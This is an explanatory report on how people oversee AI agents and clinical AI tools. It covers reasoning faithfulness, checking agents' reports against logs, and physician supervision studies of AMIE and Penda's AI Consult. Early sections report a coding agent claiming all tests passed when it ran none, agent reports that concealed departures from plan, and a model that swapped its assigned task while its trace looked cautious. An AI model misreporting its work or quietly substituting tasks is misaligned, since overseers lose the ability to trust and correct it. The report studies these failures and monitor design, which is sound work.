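Other language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best result the data allowed. A model trained to do this did fairly well when the reasoning led to a wrong answer but poorly when it led to a right one. The experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so the figures may not apply to the agents people use now. But the problem is serious for someone monitoring an agent who has time to check only three steps out of 300 and has to choose them by reading.

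A model's reasoning can also mislead users when it is stated openly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to the source documents they were given. With one group of sources, a version of Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1% of its reasoning traces that the source was misinformation, and then departed from it. Someone who read only the trace would see what looked like responsible caution. They would need to compare it with the original instruction to see that the model had replaced the assigned task with a different one.

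Du and colleagues cite findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, so it may be more informative on hard tasks than on easy ones. But designers have no general test for whether reasoning is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes tests that edit the reasoning, or remove from the model the knowledge behind one of its steps, and then check whether the answer changes. It warns that attempts to validate such tests depend on particular tasks and may not carry over to other models or settings. Users also may not see the full reasoning, because agents often display a summary.

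### Evidence the user can check

An agent's report on its own work has the same weakness as its stated reasons. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions, using data from 5,851 real sessions. The software around the agent, not the agent itself, records these logs.

On average, reports mentioned about one action in 11. This is not a serious fault in itself, because a typical session had 59 actions and users don't want a report that lists them all. Unsupported claims in some reports are a more serious problem. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed that it had run none and had only searched the text of the test files. Reports also resembled the original plan more closely the further the agent had departed from it, which is when users most need to know what happened.

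Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claimed result to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action in the log. A user can then open the test results, or see that there are none. These records are more reliable than the agent's account because they don't depend on the agent describing its work correctly. In the Magentic-UI study, the participant who believed the log's report of three items could have checked the cart.

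Users need the evidence in a form they can use. An ordinary link to a listings site may open its front page, without the search, filters and sorting the agent used. Zhang and colleagues' system reopens the pages the agent relied on with those settings in place and highlights the relevant parts. The user in the Detroit example could therefore see that the agent had searched the wrong location and correct it on the page. In a test with 14 people, those who completed tasks correctly did so faster and with less effort when they had the system. It found 86.3% of the relevant pages in the researchers' own test set, so users would sometimes miss one.

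Using a second AI to check the work may bring back the problem of the green ticks. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each of 99 claims, and it approved 66. A person who checked the same claims found support for only 36. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a newer one might be stricter. Even so, a tick from an AI judge should link to the evidence behind it.

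Even when an agent provides evidence, users still have to check it, and they can miss errors. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could see and run the faulty code but missed most of the defects. Evidence also shows only where the agent looked. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete. To help users judge completeness, a screen would also have to show which searches found nothing and which obvious sources the agent never opened.

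## Physicians signing off an AI's consultations

A physician who approves an AI's consultation judges finished work, like someone checking a computer agent's answer, but she also takes responsibility for what happens to the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google system designed for this arrangement. g-AMIE interviews a patient by text chat and writes up the case, but it must not tell the patient a diagnosis or recommend tests or treatment. A physician later reads the case, edits it, and decides whether to send the advice to the patient.

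Guardrailed-AMIE (g-AMIE) is a version of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), Google's research system for medical conversations. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice.

### What ten physicians asked for

Vedadi and colleagues first interviewed ten outpatient physicians by video for an hour each. The physicians had from six to more than 30 years' experience. They spent the first half of the interview explaining how they use patients' charts to make decisions. The researchers then asked them to imagine an AI that checks in with them by text before finishing a visit, as a doctor in training would. Each physician spent 20 minutes designing a screen for supervising this AI and then explained the design.

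All ten wanted the case written up as a SOAP note, the format they had trained with. It has four parts:

- **Subjective:** what the patient reports, including symptoms and medical history.
- **Objective:** measurements, examination findings and test results.
- **Assessment:** the possible diagnoses and the reasons for them.
- **Plan:** the next steps, such as tests, treatment and referrals.

The physicians also wanted the full transcript, to see how the AI had reached its conclusions and work out what else to ask. They wanted to be able to edit every part of the note, which they considered crucial for accuracy.

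A designer then drafted the interface from these findings, as Stutz and Harris (2025) explain in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*. The "clinician cockpit" has the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. Below the message, the physician can either send it or request a follow-up consultation.

The transcript lets the physician check the AI's note against what the patient actually wrote. The cockpit also shows a ranked list of possible diagnoses with reasons, but no confidence score. A score was not among the physicians' main requests, perhaps because they started without any suggestions, whereas the Geneva participants had a card that suggested one.

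The researchers came up with the two options, sending the message or following up, and told the physicians in the instructions that they would either let the AI share its plan or talk to the patient themselves. The interviews were therefore unlikely to reveal whether two options were enough. Physicians who later used the cockpit said two were not enough.

### A patient with stomach pain

In one simulated consultation, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. g-AMIE asked about her meals, bowel movements, medicines and family history. When it summarised her answers and asked whether it had missed anything, she mentioned for the first time that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. She asked whether she could have cancer, and g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review the conversation.

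The note gave a peptic ulcer as the most likely diagnosis. It recommended a drug to reduce stomach acid and an urgent endoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the stomach with a camera. The overseeing physician approved the message after adding a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned, especially with blood or severe pain.

This was a sensible addition, but the physician left other gaps. The patient had told g-AMIE that she took ibuprofen for headaches, and ibuprofen can cause ulcers and make them bleed. The message advised her to avoid spicy food, large meals and alcohol, but not ibuprofen. Her ibuprofen use was in the transcript, but to act on it the physician had to notice an omission in a plan that otherwise looked complete. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the physician also did not add the name or dose of the acid-reducing drug.

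### Sixty scenarios and three kinds of interviewer

The trial used 60 scenarios. An actor performed each one three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a junior physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same rules as the AI, so they took the history by text, gave no advice, and wrote a note and a message. Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had done the interview. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Other physicians rated the notes before and after this review.

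| | g-AMIE | Junior physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the interview | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

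The comparison is unfair to the clinicians, as the researchers acknowledge. Google designed the procedure for an AI, and none of the clinicians had trained for it. Medical schools often teach physicians to form a diagnosis as they take the history, so having to withhold one may have disrupted the clinicians' reasoning. The clinicians also couldn't examine anyone.

The 93.3% acceptance rate measures agreement and makes the oversight look better than it was. Independent raters considered the overseeing physician's decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios. In 43.3%, they thought the physician had not edited the message appropriately.

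Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But physicians don't normally consult by typing, so the saving compared with an ordinary appointment is unknown. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and rated them about as good as their own. They reported no significant time savings, because they were responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything. Physicians may save more time with g-AMIE because it also conducts the interview, but they would lose some of that saving if they checked every line of a note against the transcript.

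### What the physicians' edits added

The raters scored each note before and after the review, so the trial can show what the overseeing physicians contributed. Their edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 of the 60 scenarios (21.7%), better in 4 and neither better nor worse in 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20.

The physicians' edits to the plans tended to worsen g-AMIE's choice of tests but improve its follow-up recommendations. Overall, the raters found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or the plans.

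Edits improved the clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 12 scenarios for the junior physicians and 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Part of the difference may be regression to the mean, since a poor list of diagnoses has more room to improve than a good one. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model. With a stronger model, reviewers would have even fewer mistakes to correct and more good work that their edits could make worse.

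Vedadi and colleagues report that the physicians consistently corrected invented details, but they don't say how many the physicians caught or missed. Errors in details can affect the diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder to be less likely.

Many edits only shortened g-AMIE's notes. Physicians often deleted its justification for the diagnoses, which is the kind of reasoning an agent should show at the second level of agent transparency. They may have found the justification useful before deleting it, or they may have considered it clutter. Either way, the reasons are missing from the note if the doctor has to defend the decision. The cockpit could store the justification separately, so that physicians could shorten the note without losing the reasons.

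The researchers later interviewed seven of the overseeing physicians, who described the editing as mentally demanding. They felt each note had to suit the patient, other clinicians and the billing department. They also complained that g-AMIE often described symptoms in one long paragraph, and asked for bullet points. Yet they preferred overseeing g-AMIE to overseeing the clinicians.

### Whether the ratings were fair

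Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the raters' standards may have penalised useful edits or rewarded the wrong things. Doctors tend to favour short notes, for example, but that preference may not suit notes written by an AI. They cite a study of emergency departments in which raters agreed much less about the quality of notes once scribes wrote them. The overseeing physicians and the raters may also have had different clinics in mind. An edit made for billing could look pointless to a rater thinking only about treatment.

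This explanation is reasonable for the ratings of readability and completeness, but less convincing for the diagnoses, because the raters compared those with an answer key. They still had to judge how appropriate each list of diagnoses was, so some of the changes may reflect the rater's taste, though the key leaves less room for it.

The researchers also blame the interface, which gave physicians only two ways to respond. In later interviews, physicians wanted to call the patient, schedule tests or send the patient straight to emergency care. A physician worried about internal bleeding could only add a warning to the message or request a follow-up. More options might well have led to better decisions, but the lack of them wouldn't explain why physicians made the list of diagnoses worse when they edited it. Lack of training could be part of the reason, since the physicians received only general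 instructions.

The trial also can't show which parts of the cockpit helped, because every overseeing physician used the same one. Testing a version without the transcript, for instance, would have shown whether physicians used the transcript to catch errors. The trial reveals little about automation bias either, because the physicians didn't know which cases came from an AI. Experiments that give doctors deliberately wrong AI advice test this bias more directly.

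### A hundred conversations under live supervision

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One hundred adults with urgent but non-emergency complaints chatted with it up to five days before an appointment. This version told patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat, before any physician had approved them. The researchers therefore had a physician watch every conversation live by video call and screen sharing, with the physician's camera and microphone off.

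Seven physicians took turns as supervisors. They had instructions to stop a conversation in any of four situations:

1. They were immediately concerned that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
2. The interaction with the AI caused the patient significant distress.
3. They saw a potential for clinical harm.
4. The patient asked to end the session.

The supervisors never stopped a chat, but in three cases the supervisor spoke to the patient during or after it. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and in another, explained when to seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE, which had told the patient that a past operation was in the future.

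AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases the researchers could follow up, and its first choice was right in 56%. Raters who did not know the source found its diagnoses and plans about as good overall as those of the patients' doctors, though the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had examined the patients and could read AMIE's conversation, while AMIE had no access to medical records.

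The patients' own doctors received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, the doctors said they had not had a chance to read either. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records system, so staff had to email the documents. In 75% of the other 44 surveys, doctors said the material was helpful.

Brodeur and colleagues withheld AMIE's reasoning from these doctors because it was too long to read before a visit. Their analysis suggests the reasoning would have been a poor guide anyway. AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on but was not associated with the accuracy of its diagnoses.

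### Why zero stops says little about the supervisors

The supervising physicians never stopped any of AMIE's conversations, which *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) presents as evidence that the conversations were safe. It is some evidence of safety, especially since other physicians also rated the conversations highly. But it doesn't show how well the supervisors would have caught a dangerous failure, because they may never have faced one.

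The number of stops depends on how often the AI fails and how often the supervisor notices. Suppose one conversation in 100 contains a failure that should trigger a stop, and supervisors notice every one. The chance of no stops in 100 conversations is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If one conversation in 50 contains such a failure and supervisors notice only half of these failures, the chance is the same. The study's count of stops can't distinguish these situations, although the second AI fails twice as often and its supervisors miss half of its failures.

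Even with perfect supervisors, 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare failures. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at a 95% confidence level. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period, so that rate would have meant around 43 failures if every patient had used AMIE.

The researchers also excluded many of the patients most likely to need a stop by not recruiting people who needed emergency care, were known to be pregnant or had a mental health complaint. They left two further conversations out of the 100 because these turned out to concern pregnancy and mental health. Patients knew that someone was watching, which may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with claims they had found online. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

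The three remarks are better evidence about the supervisors than the absence of stops, because they show that someone was paying attention at least some of the time. The researchers also paused after the first ten patients to review the transcripts and check that the supervision was working. But they don't report how many errors the supervisors missed over the whole study.

People are also worse at finding things that rarely occur. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. All six found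 seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in daily practice.

The session differed from daily practice in other ways, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment. People searching for a target missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth.

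These exact rates may not apply to AMIE's supervisors, who read conversations rather than search images. But people who use AI describe a similar loss of attention. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one regular user said they checked an AI's work at first but became "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became careful again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist, a kind of reminder that a supervisor who never sees AMIE fail doesn't get.

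Evans and colleagues suggest measuring this by making planted cases a routine part of quality control. In their study, radiologists learned that a planted case was a test when they tried to report its abnormality. A hospital using g-AMIE could similarly add simulated consultations to the review queue, including some in which the plan overlooks a drug the patient has mentioned, and count how many of the errors physicians catch. It would also need to plant sound consultations to see how often physicians spoil good work. For live supervision, actors could play patients while the AI makes a scripted mistake. Planted cases take up physicians' time, but without them a hospital would have to wait for real failures to find out whether its monitors notice them.

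Google has launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care. A larger study will probably include more serious failures, but it will measure how well the monitors perform only if someone independently looks for the failures they missed.

### Live or later review

A live supervisor can step in before a patient acts on bad advice, or when a patient describes an emergency. But a physician has to watch each conversation from start to finish, so the clinic saves none of that physician's time. Supervisors at Beth Israel Deaconess also had to help some patients set up screen sharing, and the arrangement excluded people who had only a phone.

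Reviewing a case afterward takes physicians less time, and they can do it whenever it suits them. This works for g-AMIE because the patient receives no advice until a physician approves it. But the delay can be dangerous. The woman who described possible internal bleeding was told only that she would get instructions by email. She was an actor, but a real patient might have needed an immediate warning. g-AMIE would need some way to alert a physician immediately in such cases.

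A physician who reviews the consultation afterward also can't ask the patient questions during the interview. g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs the scenario writers had listed, more than either group of clinicians did. Even a good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them, but if an important answer is missing, the reviewer has to request a follow-up or decide without it.

Some services use arrangements in between. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chatbot from the company Alan. A doctor must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. This limits how long an error can go uncorrected, but the service still needs enough doctors to keep up with the chats. Another option is to alert a clinician to possible errors while the patient is still in the room.

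*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes a service that supports people between therapy sessions and has held 350,000 conversations, too many for clinicians to read even afterwards. Software scores every conversation, and clinicians read a selection. They give priority to those with safety alerts and read more of those that are unusually long or have low scores. They also read a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag.

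The random sample lets the service estimate how many problems its software misses. Suppose clinicians read 1,000 of 100,000 unflagged conversations and find a serious problem in two. The software has probably missed about 200 in total, although with only two cases the true number could be much lower or higher. If clinicians read only flagged conversations, they would miss these problems, and the service might conclude that there were none.

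## Clinic staff in Kenya with an AI that checks their notes

The physicians who oversee g-AMIE correct notes that an AI has written. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians see the patients and write the notes, and an AI tool called AI Consult looks for mistakes in them. The clinician still monitors the AI, because she decides whether to act on each warning. Because she records her own view before the AI comments, researchers can see what she changed afterwards.

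Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. They treat people of all ages for almost any complaint, often with no senior colleague to consult.

### From a button to a background check

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) traces the tool's history back to 2019 and 2020, when Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its records software. The trees, along with other quality work, raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But they couldn't help with conditions that nobody had written rules for.

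The first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, let a large language model comment on any visit, but only if the clinician clicked a button and chose what it should review. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct, practical advice.

There is conflicting evidence about that version's safety. Penda's own staff reviewed 100 cases and found no harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. At that rate, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include harmful advice. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, unless the tool or the cases had changed.

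The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background of every visit. Whenever the clinician finishes a key section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. The table gives examples for treatment:

| Colour | What the clinician sees | Typical treatment problem |
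|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | None found |
| Yellow | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore | A cough syrup of doubtful value, or an acceptable drug that is not the usual first choice |
| Red | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing | An unnecessary antibiotic, a wrong dose or a missing essential drug |

### When to interrupt

Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to take it back. But if the check runs too early, the AI criticises unfinished notes. After several attempts, Penda decided to run the check when the clinician moves on from a section of the record.

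This rule needed an exception. Sometimes a red alert about one section appeared while the clinician was already typing the next. The software treated closing the alert as leaving the new section, so it checked the half-written text and could produce another red alert. Repeated pop-ups like these lead to alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they start to ignore them.

Penda set the severity thresholds by giving the model written rules and examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered many red alerts at first. The alerts were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to drastically change how they wrote histories to avoid them all, so Penda relaxed the rule.

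The first design had only red pop-ups. Penda added a yellow signal for problems worth mentioning but not serious enough to interrupt the clinician. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

Some problems appeared only in daily use. Staff watching clinicians at work found that responses had slowed because so many people were using the tool at once. Engineers reduced the average wait to under three seconds. Penda had already chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, since even good advice is of little use if it arrives after the clinician has decided.

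### One red alert in detail

In one case from Korom and colleagues' paper, a 17-month-old child had watery diarrhoea but was not dehydrated, and a stool test found no blood or parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and planned to give rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, a drug that treats certain bacterial and parasitic infections.

AI Consult responded with a red alert, which meant the clinician was to deal with the problem before going on. The reason given was that metronidazole is not needed for uncomplicated gastroenteritis unless there is evidence of a parasite, which the clinician could check against the stool test. The suggested action was to drop the metronidazole, continue the salts and zinc, monitor the child's hydration, and teach the carer the warning signs of dehydration.

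The clinician removed the metronidazole and specified 115 ml of rehydration solution after each loose stool. The child weighed 11.5 kg, so this matches the guideline of 10 ml per kilogram. The final note doesn't mention the warning signs, so a strict reviewer might conclude that the clinician only partly followed the advice.

The suggested action belongs to the first level of agent transparency, and the reason for it belongs to the second. The alert gave one projected outcome, needless exposure to antibiotics, but didn't show how sure the AI was. The colour doesn't show this either, because red can mean that harm is likely or that it would be severe.

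Reasons also help clinicians reject bad alerts. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. If the alert explains that tablets would do, the clinician can see that the AI has overlooked the vomiting.

### Persuading clinicians to act

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the others, the software ran the same checks but hid the results. This let Penda compare how often each group's visits were "left in red", meaning the AI's last response on at least one part of the visit was still red.

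At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. During this time, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. The alerts were not yet reliably visible, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

Penda then began a campaign in which respected colleagues coached clinicians, managers presented cases where an alert had improved care, and each clinician learned how their left-in-red rate compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

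This rate measures agreement with the AI. A clinician could lower it by correcting a mistake, but also by obeying a mistaken alert or by adding a sentence that satisfied the software. Still, the colours did carry information. Physicians who had not seen them rated the visits, and found these error rates:

| AI's last response | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
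| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

A third of the treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error by the physicians' standards. A clinician who takes the tick as approval would miss these errors, which is the kind of omission that automation bias produces. In one case, AI Consult did not suggest an alternative to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. For tests ordered, the colour had no clear relationship with the error rate.

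### The 2025 study

The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, across 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians used the written records to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a treatment error in about one in 14 visits. During the first month, before the campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. The campaign probably helped, but Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its thresholds.

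Over the study, the share of visits in which the AI's first response on any part was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the AI pointed them out. They may also have learned which details in a note prevent a red response. The fall in first-response alerts about treatment supports the first explanation, since a clinician can't avoid those just by writing a longer history.

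The error rates are also open to doubt, because clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a rater who sees only the notes may mistake a fuller record for better care. The raters also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. When Penda called them about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

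OpenAI funded this study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and helped analyse and report the results. Several authors work there, and the tool runs on an OpenAI model.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later trial that tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

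The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted odds ratio favours AI Consult. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds of failure were lower with the tool than without it. The ratio calculated directly from the counts is 1.08, but it was 0.77 after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers.

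An invented example shows how this can happen. Patients at clinic X are sicker than those at clinic Y, and the AI group happens to see more of them:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic Y | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because three quarters of the AI group's patients attended the clinic where failures are common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

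Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the gap between their two figures, but their patients were spread just as unevenly. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. With only about six officers per clinic, random assignment can easily produce such imbalances. A few busy officers with unusually many failures could also have affected the raw figures more than the adjusted one.

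The adjusted result is still uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data fit anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, and it was too small to establish a more modest benefit. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 13 fewer to one more.

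Two features of the trial may have hidden some of the benefit. It ran without a campaign to make clinicians act on the alerts, so it came closer to testing the tool alone. The earlier study, in the same network, had also ended only four days before enrolment began, so some officers in the control group had probably just spent 11 weeks using AI Consult and may have kept any habits they learned from it.

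### Better notes, similar prescriptions

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. However, the software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record, which could improve a note more than the care it describes.

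Specific decisions changed much less. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the control group, and the share of correct antibiotic decisions was similar. Clinicians diagnosed and treated high blood pressure about as often with the tool as without it. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool. That is more than the four cents it cost to run the model, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system.

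### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The same physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% and mostly so in another 42.4%. But clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3%, and did not follow 23.2%. The physicians judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

It would be easy to read that last figure as the share of good warnings that clinicians ignored. However, the article says only that the panel judged whether a decision to follow the advice or not was "clinically justified", and gives no criteria. A diagram breaks the judgements down without labelling every count. The table arranges the counts so that they match the reported totals:

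| | Followed fully | Followed in part | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or mostly safe advice | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral advice | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or somewhat unsafe advice | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| Response justified | 180 | 86 | 18 |
| Response unjustified | 15 | 487 | 214 |

In most of the unjustified responses, the clinician had followed some of the advice. Complete rejections that the panel considered unjustified made up 21.4% of the alerts. An alert can contain several suggestions, as the one about metronidazole did, and a clinician who stops a harmful drug but skips a minor suggestion has followed the most important one. The published figures don't separate such cases from those in which the clinician followed the minor suggestion but didn't stop the drug.

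The panel also seems to have judged the responses largely by whether the AI was right. It accepted 180 of the 195 responses that followed the advice fully, which is exactly the number in which the advice was safe. It accepted only 18 of the 232 rejections. If the panel did judge this way, the 71.6% adds little to the other figures, which already show that the advice was usually sound and clinicians seldom followed all of it. The panel could not know about reasons that the clinician had not written down.

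Clinicians often under-relied on the AI. They showed some ability to tell good advice from bad, rejecting 40% of unsafe alerts and 22% of safe ones. But they fully followed about the same share of each, 21% of unsafe alerts and 20% of safe ones. The rates for unsafe alerts are rough because there were only 42 such alerts.

Timing may explain some of the rejections. Korom and colleagues found that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. To act on an alert at that point, the clinician would have to call the patient back, however good the alert's reasoning was.

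### A second opinion from someone who saw the patient

The reviewers in both Kenyan studies judged care from records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), physicians also examined the patients. The study included 21 community health workers and 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

Each health worker interviewed a patient and wrote a plan. A language model commented on the plan in a few sentences, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician at the clinic then saw the same patient independently and provided the treatment. The physician also compared the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. In early visits, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first, so the researchers used only later visits for these ratings.

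Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They reported that the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Slightly fewer revised plans left out a needed medicine, but useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

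Academic physicians then reviewed 59 of these patients' records, chosen because the clinic physicians had seen serious problems or large changes in them. They found that the revisions cut the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the clinic physicians' ratings showed a drop of 4 points, which could again be due to chance.

Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to treat it, and the academics gave more credit for this than the clinic physicians did. The academics may have been right, since they had more training and may have judged the long-term risks better. But the clinic physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that the extra treatment would work or that the patients wanted it. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, favourable reviews of records,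 such as those in Kenya, are weaker evidence of better care than they appear.

Laboratory tests offered an objective check. After the AI's feedback, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, and only one was positive. They also dropped about 30 malaria tests, nearly all of them unnecessary. In one of these cases, the AI gave sound advice to confirm that the test was positive before giving the malaria drug, but the health worker misapplied it by removing the test and keeping the drug. The patient did have malaria.

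Abaluck and colleagues also used a newer model, GPT-5, to sort the AI's recommendations by whether they would bring the plan closer to the physician's. The AI suggested nearly four changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed 37% of the changes that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that moved it away. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, but such similar rates suggest that the health workers had little basis for telling good recommendations from bad ones. They did better with advice to patients, such as drinking more fluids, following 34% of the helpful suggestions and 12% of the unhelpful ones.

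The settings differ enough that the Nigerian result doesn't overturn the Kenyan ones. The Nigerian health workers would normally have referred 77% of the cases in the study to a physician. They also knew their plans would not affect anyone's treatment. Their AI commented once, on a complete plan, whereas AI Consult comments while the clinician is still working and sorts its warnings by severity.

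Both tools can read only what the clinician has recorded. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the physicians' account of each patient's symptoms in place of the health workers', its test recommendations moved closer to the physicians' choices, but most of the gap remained. In Kenya, three of the 12 patient safety reports during the 2025 study involved visits in which the record lacked necessary details or the patient left before care was complete, so no alert based on those notes could have prevented the problem.

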